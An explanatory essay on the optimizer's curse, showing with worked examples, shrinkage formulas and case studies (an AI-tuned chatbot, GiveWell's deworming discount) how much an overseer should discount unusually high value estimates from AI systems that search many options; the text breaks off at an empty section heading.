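# How much to discount AI recommendations that look unusually valuable

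## Why the best-looking proposal tends to disappoint

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out, on average, to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is honest and unbiased on its own. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and thought their profession had largely overlooked it.

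The effect applies directly to AI systems that search through many possible actions and recommend one. Suppose such a system looks through a company's possible projects and recommends one that it values at $20 million. We call the recommended action, together with its stated value, a proposal, and we call the person or body that decides whether to act on it the overseer (economists would say the principal). The overseer has to judge how much of the $20 million to believe.

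The $20 million is the estimate, y. The true value, θ, is what the project would be worth on average if the company carried it out. In a passage reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), Smith and Winkler describe it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The actual estimate might come from a $50,000 study. The eventual result can differ from the true value because it also depends on luck after the decision, so a project with a true value of $16 million might return $30 million or lose money.

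The error is the estimate minus the true value, which is $4 million here. Its standard deviation, written s, measures how large errors typically are. If errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of them fall between −s and s. An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repetitions.

An overseer almost never learns the true value of a single project, so one poor result proves little. Over many decisions the luck averages out, leaving the average error of the chosen proposals, which is above zero because of the curse.

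### How choosing creates the bias

Suppose two proposals are each worth $16 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be $4 million too high or $4 million too low, independently of the other. Each estimate averages $16 million, so neither is biased, but the overseer introduces a bias by acting on the higher one. The higher estimate is $20 million in three of the four equally likely combinations and $12 million in the fourth, so it averages $18 million, which is $2 million more than either proposal is worth.

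The curse depends on the errors being at least partly independent. Smith and Winkler, whose two-option example this follows, point out that estimates for related options often share an ingredient, such as a single guess at the amount of oil in a field. If the shared guess moves both estimates up or down together, the overseer sees $20 million half the time and $12 million the other half, and choosing adds no bias. The shared error remains, but it would also be there with only one option. Treating partly shared errors as independent therefore overstates the curse.

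Their best-known example has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The estimates are unbiased, independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is therefore the largest of three random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, which averages 0.85 (exactly 3/(2√π), or about 0.846). All of that is error. The average error in the highest estimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so with three equally good projects and a standard deviation of $4 million, the winner's estimate would exceed its true value by $3.4 million on average. With more options, the average excess would be larger.

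The options need not be equal, and the errors need not be normal. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Then:

y_c − θ_c ≥ y_c − θ_b ≥ y_b − θ_b

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last term is the error on the best option. The estimates don't affect which option is best, so this error averages zero. The first term, the error on the chosen option, must therefore average at least zero. It averages more than zero if errors sometimes give another option a higher estimate than the best one.

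### How large the disappointment is

Equal true values are in a sense the worst case. When one option is far better than the rest, it wins whatever its error, so its estimate remains unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values are equally spaced. The table gives some of their results, with the gap between neighboring values and the disappointment in units of s.

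| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected in 2007 | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 figures are too low, except in the first row. Tim Nieman, a consultant, alerted Smith and Winkler to the problem, and in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they attributed it to an error in their simulation. The disappointment still shrinks as the gap widens, but far more slowly than they first reported. At a gap of 1, it is about two and a half times the printed figure. The old figures still circulate (Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, reproduce them), and an overseer who relied on them would conclude that a modest spread among the options nearly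 eliminates the disappointment. On the corrected figures, the true values must be two or three standard deviations apart before the overseer can more or less ignore it.

Suppose three projects are truly worth $12 million, $16 million and $20 million, and the errors in the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $4 million. The overseer would pick the best project about three times in four and would overestimate the chosen project's value by roughly $2.2 million on average.

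These figures are averages over many choices, for true values that the simulation fixed in advance. A real overseer does not know the true values, so the averages do not give the discount for one particular estimate of $20 million. That discount also depends on what comparable proposals are usually worth.

### Regression to the mean

The prior is the distribution of true values among comparable proposals. If most of these proposals are worth around $5 million, an estimate of $20 million could reflect an unusually good proposal, an unusually large overestimate, or, as is usually the case, some of both.

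Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, analyzes this problem for a boss who receives profit estimates from honest staff. Before the staff measure anything, a positive error is as likely as a negative one. Among the estimates that come out above average, though, positive errors are more common, because a positive error raises the estimate. If the staff measured one of these projects again with a new, independent error, the second estimate would tend to be lower than the first but still above the average for all projects. This regression to the mean is the basis for the usual correction, which moves the estimate part of the way back toward the prior mean.

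Regression to the mean applies even when there is only one proposal, so a high estimate should be discounted then too. Unusually low estimates likewise tend to be too low, but as Rasmusen notes, the boss would reject those projects anyway, so the firm mostly experiences the disappointments.

Versions of this argument are older than the name "optimizer's curse". In 1974, K. C. Brown published a note in the *Journal of Finance* on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital projects. Rasmusen credits Brown, along with later work by Smidt, with observing that estimates for adopted projects will look overoptimistic because firms do not adopt projects with low estimates. In 1984, Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*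 (2025) credits Harrison and March with interpreting the effect as regression to the mean.

### The winner's curse in auctions

In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described a closely related problem when they tried to explain oil companies' poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper that examined their hypothesis in a formal model, quotes them as saying that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize."

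Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two forms of the curse. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder one, the winner may still profit, but the prize is worth less than the winner's experts estimated. The milder form has much the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse. But in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one object, and the one who overestimates it most tends to win, while an overseer gets estimates of many objects from one source. A bidder also has to think about rivals, which the overseer doesn't have. With more rivals, a bidder has to bid higher to win, but winning is also more likely to mean that the bidder overestimated.

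Thaler describes a classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids in 48 auctions averaged $10.01. The winners overpaid by about $2 on average, even though the students as a group underestimated the jars' value.

The evidence from real leases is less clear. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. He also cites another that used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found that firms would have made profits. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

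### Plain optimism

Optimism biases the estimates themselves, so it raises the figures for rejected projects as well as for the chosen one. To an overseer, this bias and the effect of selecting the highest estimate can look the same. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high, and many blamed inexperience or deliberate exaggeration. They may have been right, but honest staff with noisy estimates would give the same impression to anyone who mostly follows up the projects that went ahead.

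Two checks help distinguish overestimates caused by selection from those caused by the estimation method itself. The overseer can look at errors across all proposals, including any rejected ones whose value can be found out. They can also measure the chosen proposal again, using data that played no part in choosing it. Repeating the same method on fresh data will tend to lower an estimate that selection inflated, but if the method itself overestimates value, the new estimate will be too high as well.

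Mistaking a selection effect for biased estimates leads to bad corrections. In *Naive Calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2024) describe an entrepreneur whose records cover only the projects she carried out. She sees that estimates exceeded results on average, concludes that the estimates are biased, and subtracts the average excess from every new one. As a result, she carries out only projects with higher estimates. Those overshoot by more, so she subtracts even more the next time.

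Suppose that revenues are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that a project costs 0.4, and that an estimate is exactly right half the time and pure noise otherwise. Under their formulas, she ends up subtracting 0.13 from every estimate and rejecting any project with an estimate below 0.53. The correct cutoff is 0.30. Her mistake is to apply the same discount to middling estimates when only high ones need it.

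### When a disappointing choice is still the right one

Disappointment does not mean that the overseer picked the wrong project. *The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the decision may be sound even though its stated value is wrong. In the extreme case of three worthless options, the disappointment is the greatest in the table, yet no other choice would have been better or worse.

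A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, shows the same thing in a less artificial setting. It compares 30 charitable programmes whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top-ranked programme's estimate was typically about 25% too high. That programme was actually the best in just over half of the runs, and it was still the one to fund, because discounting equally reliable estimates by the same rule doesn't change their order.

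That defence fails when some estimates are much noisier than others. In a second simulation, titotal gave half of the programmes errors four times as large, with true effects no better on average. One of these noisier programmes then had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it usually wasn't the best programme. Ignoring them and funding the well-measured programme with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the programme with the highest estimate overall.

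The size of the overstatement also matters when the overseer compares a proposal with a known amount, such as its cost. If the project estimated to be worth $20 million costs $17 million and is really worth $16 million, the company should turn it down, even though it may well be the best project on the list.

### What changes when an AI does the searching

A team of analysts might develop a handful of projects in a month, but an AI system can generate and score hundreds or thousands before it shows the overseer one, and the overseer may never learn how many there were. Even if none of the candidates improves on the current plan, the one with the highest score will look like an improvement. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) makes this point about AI tools that rewrite a language model's instructions and keep the best version.

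Searching through a very large number of candidates can make the final choice worse. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared five ways of generating candidate designs for training image classifiers, using a quick, rough score to choose among the designs. In one setting, brute-force search produced the highest average score of the five and the lowest average result after full training. The paper argues that language models did better partly because they avoided this kind of search, though it would take a further control to separate the quality of their candidates from the effect of the selection rule. If the paper's explanation is right, an AI that proposes a few well-considered options leaves the overseer with less to correct.

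Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement directly. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time over 20 rounds, and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a set of test questions. They then checked the final version on 600 questions not used in the selection. The score used for selection was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Some of this overstatement built up because the system reused the same questions in every round, whereas Smith and Winkler's examples involve a single choice.

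Hu and Tang started a newer model from instructions that were already good. In the runs with 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two text-sorting tasks, but accuracy on the unseen questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

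## Calculating a basic discount from the AI's record

An overseer who knows what comparable proposals are usually worth, and how far off the AI's estimates usually are, can calculate a discounted estimate for a proposal the AI values at $20 million. The discounted estimate is the average true value of the proposals that receive a $20 million estimate. Statisticians call this calculation shrinkage because it moves the AI's estimate toward the prior mean, which is the average value of comparable proposals. The less reliable the AI's estimate is, the further it moves.

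The calculation uses the AI's estimate (y = 20, in millions of dollars) and three other numbers. Suppose comparable projects are worth 2 on average (the prior mean, m), their true values have a standard deviation of 3 (τ), and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 4 (s). The earlier examples gave the true value of $16 million only to show how the curse works, and a real overseer wouldn't know it.

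### The formula

A possible true value θ is believable if it is close to what comparable projects are worth and if it would not take a huge error to get from θ to the estimate. If both true values and errors follow normal curves, Bayes' rule combines the two considerations by multiplying them. The probability of θ, given the estimate, is proportional to:

exp[−(θ − m)²/2τ²] × exp[−(y − θ)²/2s²]

The product is another normal curve, so its average lies at its peak. The peak is the point where the pull toward the prior mean equals the pull toward the estimate:

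(θ − m)/τ² = (y − θ)/s²

Solving for θ gives the discounted estimate:

m + B(y − m), where B = τ²/(τ² + s²)

B is the shrinkage factor, the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the overseer keeps. Here B is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. The estimate is $18 million above the prior mean, and the overseer keeps $6.5 million of that, which gives a discounted estimate of $8.5 million. The discount is $11.5 million, or 58%. If the AI's errors had a standard deviation of only $1 million, B would be 0.9 and the discounted estimate would be $18.2 million. If the project costs $10 million, the company should go ahead in the second case but not in the first.

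After the discount, the true value still has a standard deviation of s√B around the discounted estimate. Here that is $2.4 million, so the project has about a two-in-three chance of being worth between $6.1 million and $10.9 million.

The 58% discount applies only to an estimate of $20 million. With the same inputs, the discount is 51% for an estimate of $10 million and 38% for an estimate of $5 million. An estimate below $2 million should be raised.

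The formula rests on these assumptions:

- The true values of comparable proposals follow a normal curve, and before seeing the estimate the overseer has no reason to think this proposal better or worse than the others.
- The errors follow a normal curve, average zero, and have nothing to do with the true value. The AI does not, for example, overrate bad projects more than good ones.
- The overseer knows m, τ and s.
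- The estimate is the only evidence about this particular proposal.

The example itself gives some reason to doubt these assumptions. Under them, the AI's estimates have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16), or 5, so an estimate of 20 is 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and only about one estimate in 6,000 would be that high. Either the AI went through thousands of candidates or something is wrong with the inputs. For example, true values may have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve.

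The table shows what happens to the $20 million when one input changes.

| Inputs | B | Discounted estimate | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2, τ = 3, s = 4 | 0.36 | $8.5 million | 58% |
| s = 1 instead of 4 | 0.90 | $18.2 million | 9% |
| s = 8 instead of 4 | 0.12 | $4.2 million | 79% |
| τ = 6 instead of 3 | 0.69 | $14.5 million | 28% |
| m = 5 instead of 2 | 0.36 | $10.4 million | 48% |

A mistake about τ is easy to make and expensive. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction is guaranteed to remove the bias only if the assumed prior matches the real one. People who are unsure about the prior tend to choose a wide one, which leaves some of the bias in place. An overseer who sets τ at 6 when it is really 3 will expect $14.5 million from each proposal like this one but get $8.5 million on average.

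### What James-Stein and Tweedie add

Nobody observes τ directly. The James-Stein estimator gets around this by working out the amount of shrinkage from the estimates themselves. Suppose the AI has made k estimates, all with the same s, of projects whose prior mean is zero. The average squared estimate will be around τ² + s², because estimates differ partly through real differences and partly through errors. Dividing s² by that average therefore gives roughly s²/(τ² + s²), which is 1 − B. James-Stein does this with k − 2 in place of k, so the discounted estimate is:

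[1 − (k − 2)s²/Σy²] × y

If the bracket is negative, statisticians set it to zero. If the projects are not worth zero on average, the overseer can shrink the estimates toward their average instead of toward zero.

James-Stein also has a guarantee that the basic formula lacks. Wasserman (2013) explains in *Stein's Paradox* that with three or more quantities, James-Stein has a lower expected total squared error than the unshrunk estimates, whatever the true values are. This holds without a correct prior, and even when the quantities are unrelated, as in Wasserman's examples of the mass of the moon, the price of coffee and the temperature in Rome. With one or two quantities, no method can beat the unshrunk estimates for every set of true values.

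But the guarantee covers only the total, and Wasserman agrees with a commenter that some individual estimates may come out poorly. This matters to an overseer with one $20 million decision to make. If the project really is exceptional, James-Stein may shrink its estimate much too far, even while improving the AI's estimates as a group.

Tweedie's formula drops the assumption that true values follow a normal curve. It still needs normal errors with a known s, and it gives the discounted estimate as:

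y + s² × (the slope of log f at y)

Here f is the density of the AI's estimates, or how common estimates of each size are. Among unusually large estimates, the density falls as the estimates grow, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the estimate. With a normal prior, the slope is −(y − m)/(τ² + s²). In the running example that is −18/25, or −0.72, so each extra million roughly halves the density. The discount is 16 × 0.72, or $11.5 million, the same as before. If each extra million made estimates only a quarter rarer, the discount would be $4.6 million.

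The formula uses past estimates and no outcomes, so the AI can log an estimate for every candidate, including those that nobody carries out. But few past estimates will be anywhere near $20 million, so the overseer has to guess the slope where it matters. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a common remedy, Lindsey's method, which fits one smooth curve to all the estimates. The discount for the largest estimates then depends heavily on the choice of curve.

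### Estimating the inputs from past proposals

The most useful record pairs each past estimate with what the project turned out to be worth. Treating the differences between the two as errors overstates s, because outcomes also include luck that came after the decision.

The overseer can avoid this problem with regression, by plotting outcomes against estimates and fitting a straight line. The line's slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the estimates. Luck is unrelated to the estimates, so it adds scatter but leaves the covariance at τ². The slope is therefore τ²/(τ² + s²), which is B. In the running example, the line is 1.28 + 0.36 × estimate, in millions of dollars. It predicts $8.5 million for an estimate of $20 million, and the overseer doesn't have to find m, τ and s separately. The line also corrects for constant optimism, because if the AI adds $3 million to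 every estimate, the intercept drops to compensate.

If outcomes are scarce, the overseer can subtract the error variance from the variance of past estimates to get the variance of the true values. If past estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and s is 4, the variance of the true values is 25 − 16 = 9, so τ is 3. The overseer has to find s separately. In a randomized experiment, s follows from the number of participants and how much they differ. For a valuation that rests on judgment, the overseer could have the AI value the same projects several times from scratch and see how much the answers vary.

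Repeated valuations reveal only the errors that change from one attempt to the next. Suppose half of the error variance comes from assumptions that the AI makes every time. The overseer will then measure an error variance of 8, mistake the other 8 for real differences among projects, and calculate a discounted estimate of $14.2 million.

A short record also makes the discount imprecise. With 20 past estimates, a variance of 25 has a standard error of about 8, so τ² could easily be anywhere from 1 to 17, and the discounted estimate from $3 million to $11 million. With 200 estimates, the same calculation gives a range of $7.2 million to $9.5 million.

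Maximum likelihood is a better way to fit the prior when some estimates are more precise than others. Under the basic model, an estimate whose error has standard deviation sᵢ comes from a normal curve with mean m and variance τ² + sᵢ². Maximum likelihood finds the values of m and τ that make the actual record most probable. The overseer can also fit a prior with another shape. Azevedo and colleagues mention a mix of a normal curve and a spike at zero, which suits a business where many ideas do nothing, and heavy-tailed priors, which suit data like those from Microsoft's search engine Bing.

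*Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (Coey and Cunningham, 2019) describes a method that doesn't require specifying a prior. It is for A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. Coey and Cunningham randomly split every past test into two smaller tests, each with its own control group, and use the result in one half to predict the result in the other. The second result equals the true effect plus an error independent of the first, so whatever predicts it best on average also predicts the true effect best. This holds for any distribution of true effects and errors.

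On 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed, their preferred version cut mean squared error by 44% relative to the raw estimates and by 18% relative to James-Stein. Most of the gain came from using the effects on other measures as additional predictors, which splitting the data makes easy. A drawback is that the overseer learns how to shrink an estimate based on part of the data, when the real decision could use all of it. The method also needs data that the overseer can divide, so it would work for an AI that valued a project by running trials in 100 shops, but not for one that arrived at $20 million by reading reports.

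### A worked case with changes written by an AI

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied the basic formula to real proposals from an AI. Slingshot AI, which runs a mental-health chatbot called Ash, used a group of AI agents to study the chatbot's conversations and rewrite its instructions. In each of eight rounds, the company tested one to three new versions on real users for about 48 hours. It adopted the version with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, provided that version passed safety checks. In one round, no new version beat the current one.

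Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives a total improvement of 29.4%. To correct this figure, Zhu and colleagues needed a prior for the true effects of the AI's changes. They fitted it to all 19 versions tested, including those that lost, by splitting the variance in the results into true differences and noise, with more weight on the more precise tests. They estimated an average true effect of 1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88%. The standard errors averaged 3.05%, so most of the variation between versions in the tests was noise.

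| Round | Measured gain | Standard error | B | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.0% | 0.12 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.32 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.15 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 0.37 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.38 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.43 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 6.5% | 3.1% | 0.27 | 2.5% |

The discounted gains total 13.2%, less than half the original figure. Shrinkage also changed the ranking. The first round had the second-largest measured gain, but its test was so imprecise that its discounted gain is only the fourth largest.

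The 95% interval around the total runs from 4.4% to 22.7%, but it treats the fitted prior as exactly right, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteen versions is a small sample for fitting a prior. If the AI's changes all had the same effect of 1.02% (τ = 0), the seven of them would have produced a total of about 7%. If τ were twice the fitted value, the total would be about 20%.

The paper also simulates the selection in each round and subtracts the resulting bias, which gives 11.1%. This usefully checks the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the fitted prior is right, because the simulation draws its true effects from that same prior. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the period, but Zhu and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as confirmation because it was not a controlled comparison.

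Slingshot had a standard error for every estimate and had tested the losers as well as the winners. An overseer of business projects will rarely have data this good. Even so, the correction applies only to next-day retention, which the company used as a stand-in for whether the chatbot helps people.

### When the record doesn't match the proposal

Someone has to decide which past proposals to compare with the new one. If the $20 million project is a new warehouse, the comparison class could be every project the AI has valued, only the logistics projects, or only the large ones. Suppose the logistics projects were worth $6 million on average, against $2 million for all projects. If τ and s stay the same, using only the logistics projects raises the discounted estimate from $8.5 million to $11 million.

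A narrow class resembles the proposal more closely but leaves fewer records to learn from. One compromise is to shrink twice. The overseer first moves the average for logistics projects toward the average for all projects, moving it further if there are few logistics projects, and then shrinks the estimate toward that adjusted average. The overseer should pick the class before seeing the estimate, because afterward it is nearly always possible to find one that makes the project look good.

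Records usually lack outcomes for the proposals that the company rejected. How much this matters depends on why it rejected them. If it turned down everything with a low estimate, the regression line is still right for the estimates it covers, though less precise. But if managers approved low-estimate projects only when they knew something good about them, those projects will have done better than low-estimate projects usually do, which makes the line too flat. Carrying out a few randomly chosen rejected proposals would fix this, if the company can afford it. Splitting the variance and Tweedie's formula don't need the missing outcomes, as long as the AI logged all its estimates, not just the highest from each search.

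Outcomes can also be missing for accepted proposals. The charity evaluator GiveWell directed about $10 million to a program that helps Indian states give children deworming pills. It did not pay for surveys of how many children were getting the pills at the start, and according to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026), this made it hard to measure what the program achieved.

Also, by the time a company knows how a three-year project turned out, the AI model that proposed it is long out of date. The prior may partly carry over to a new model, since m and τ depend on the opportunities open to the company as well as on the AI's skill at finding them. But s measures the old model's errors. If the new model's errors are half as large, the right discounted estimate is $14.5 million, and an overseer who relies on the old record will turn down good projects.

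The overseer can have the new model value finished projects using only the information available at the time. If the model's training data included the outcomes, its errors will look smaller than they are. Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues, for example, warn that their gains may fade as the chatbot's users change.

With no record at all, the overseer has to borrow a prior from a similar organization or make one up.

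### The dispute over invented priors

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that rough estimates of how much good a donation does need very large Bayesian adjustments, but that people can rarely calculate those adjustments in a reasonable way.

The argument for large adjustments uses the formula above. Suppose past experience suggests that the value of an action averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X. If the error in that claim has a standard deviation of X, the discounted estimate is X/(X² + 1). Because the error grows with the claim, the estimate falls from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to about 0.01 for a claim of 100.

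This is why Karnofsky objects to people who multiply a suspicious estimate by 10% or 20% and consider themselves cautious. Such a cut ignores how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior mean, and it may be far too small. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that estimates need adjusting but objects that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for such extreme claims.

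Karnofsky argues against explicit calculation because every prior needs a comparison class, and the choice of class is debatable. An evaluator could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with all charities, and nobody has the averages for any of them. Even with a known average, the evaluator must judge how much weight to give it. The rating site BeerAdvocate gives every beer the equivalent of ten average reviews before counting the real ones, and it offers no formal reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believes that his intuition draws on many comparison classes at once, and that writing down only the part he can justify would make his judgment worse. He admits that people can use going with their gut as an excuse to believe what they want.

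Another commenter on the GiveWell post, David Barry, calculated how much the result depends on the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness. He supposed that a type of charity estimated to save a life for $100 was among the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260. Barry thought the size of this spread was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, another group that recommends charities.

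Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), went further in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that shrinkage may be excellent for organizations with many past estimates and well-measured results, but he objects to its use by everyone else. Muehlhauser's *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it* (2011) recommends setting a prior, applying Bayes' rule and choosing by the discounted estimates. Christian Smith replies that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution," and he thinks finding a prior is at least as hard as the original problem.

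He gives the example of an atheist who puts the probability of a god at 2% and can't say why it isn't 4% or 0.5%. Other atheists might say 10% or 0.001%. All of these mean "unlikely" in conversation, but they can lead to very different results in a calculation. He also thinks Karnofsky's position is unstable. Anyone who really has a prior in mind can draw it and do the calculation. If they can't draw it, they are using ordinary critical thinking, which is fine, but calling it a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

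Bayesians answer that the overseer can't avoid the problem by declining to name a prior. Accepting the $20 million estimate unchanged amounts to setting B at 1, as if comparable projects varied enormously in value or the AI made no errors. Cutting the estimate by half "to be safe" also implies some prior, and that prior is harder to criticize because nobody has written it down. This is a good argument for making some correction, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be.

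The formula can still help without an agreed prior if the overseer uses it to find how large τ must be for the project to be worth its cost. Suppose the project costs $10 million. With m at 2 and s at 4, the discounted estimate exceeds the cost only if τ is above 3.6. The overseer then only has to judge whether comparable projects vary by more than that. If everyone who knows the business puts τ at 3 or less, the company should decline, even if they disagree about the exact figure. If their guesses run from 2 to 10, Christian Smith is right that the formula can't settle the matter.

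For such cases, he and Karnofsky both recommend looking at the question in several independent ways. If four independent estimates average $20 million and each has an s of 4, their average has an s of 2, and the formula gives a discounted estimate of $14.5 million. Four runs of the same AI help much less, because they share many of their errors.

### GiveWell's discount for deworming

GiveWell has applied a large discount, based on judgment, to deworming programs, which give children cheap pills against parasitic worms. The main evidence that the pills raise children's incomes later in life is one randomized trial in Kenya, with follow-up surveys about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. On average, the surveys suggested an income gain of roughly 10%. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) explains that the organization doubted this figure because there was little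 other good evidence, nobody knew quite how the pills would have such an effect, and the effect was surprisingly large.

*GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen, 2023) reports that GiveWell's prior was a gain of about 1%, and that its best guess after taking the trial into account was about 1.4%. That best guess was 13% of the measured effect, a discount of 87%. In the basic formula, those figures imply a B of only about 0.04, as if the trial's error were about five times as large as the spread of plausible effects. Most of the final 1.4% comes from the prior, which Cohen says rests on a rough analysis with several subjective judgments.

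The same document shows why discounting every estimate by the same percentage would be a mistake. When Cohen treated the three surveys as measuring different effects, he kept 7% of the largest estimate and 19% of the smallest, which left gains of 1.6% and 1.3%. Keeping 13% of each would have given 3.0% and 0.9%.

A large discount can also become an excuse for not looking into specific problems. In *Deworming and decay*, outside researchers at the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that the measured effect of deworming shrank from one survey to the next, while GiveWell modeled it as constant. A GiveWell staff member replied in part that the organization had already applied a conservative discount. GiveWell later applied a further 10% discount for possible decay and credited the institute's criticism.

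Worm infections were unusually heavy during the Kenyan trial, partly because of an El Niño event, so from the start GiveWell has applied a separate reduction to programs in places with fewer worms. Shrinkage doesn't cover this difference, because it corrects for the chance that the trial's result was wrong for the children in it. Whether the result applies to other children is a question about the comparison class.

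GiveWell eventually removed deworming from its top charities because of the uncertainty, though it still estimated that the programs were highly cost-effective (Devex, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). By May 2025 it was winding down most of its support. Its model had assumed that children would face the original risk of infection if the programs stopped (GiveWell, 2025). In Kenya, the share of people with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% a decade later, so the model probably overstated the value of continuing, even if GiveWell had chosen the 13% well.

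## Allowing for how many options the AI searched

The basic formula does not include the number of proposals the AI looked at. Discounting the $20 million project further because it was the best of 10,000 would often be a mistake, even though the highest estimate from a larger search is, on average, further above its true value. Whether a further discount is justified depends on whether the AI compared many projects or valued one project many times, and on how much the overseer really knows about comparable projects.

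### How the overstatement grows

The largest of K random draws from a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is, on average, 1.03 when K is 4, 1.77 when K is 16 and about 2.5 when K is 100. If the AI searches K equally good proposals and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of s, the highest estimate exceeds its true value by an average of this number times s. If s is $4 million, the highest of 100 estimates is about $10 million too high on average.

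If the proposals differ in true value, part of the winner's lead is real. In the running example, the estimates have a standard deviation of $5 million, and on average 64% of the winner's distance above the prior mean is error. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, each rounded separately.

| Proposals searched | Expected largest draw | Average highest estimate | Average true value of the winner | Average overstatement |
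|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 21.3 | 8.9 | 12.3 |

Searching 10,000 proposals instead of 100 raises the overstatement by only about half, and the larger search also finds better projects. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), overestimates the expected largest draw in small searches. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four draws.

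### Why the size of the search may not matter

Under the basic model, the discounted estimate is $8.5 million whether the AI searched ten proposals or ten thousand. Subtracting the last column from the AI's estimate would be wrong under this model, leaving $12 million if the AI had searched 100 proposals and $7.7 million if it had searched 10,000. The last column averages over every estimate that a search might produce, but the overseer already knows that this estimate is $20 million.

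The statistician Philip Dawid made the general argument in 1994. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, quotes his reason, which is that Bayesian posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data." Whether an estimate of $20 million is the highest depends on the other estimates. Once the estimate is fixed, its chance of winning is the same whether the project is worth $5 million or $15 million. The probability of a true value θ, given the estimate y and the fact that the AI chose it, is therefore proportional to:

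P(θ) × P(y | θ) × P(chosen | y)

The last factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels. A larger search more often produces an estimate of $20 million, but projects with that estimate are still worth $8.5 million on average.

Senn checked this by simulating drug experiments that each compared ten treatments. In 500 experiments he picked one treatment at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measured effect. He then fitted a line for each group, predicting true effects from measured ones. The slope was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, and the formula gives 0.20 for both.

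Knowing the size of the search still helps in judging whether the inputs are right, the doubt raised earlier. If the running example's inputs are right, the best of 10,000 proposals would have an estimate of at least $20 million in about four out of five searches, but the best of ten would reach that in only about one in 600.

### When the other proposals matter

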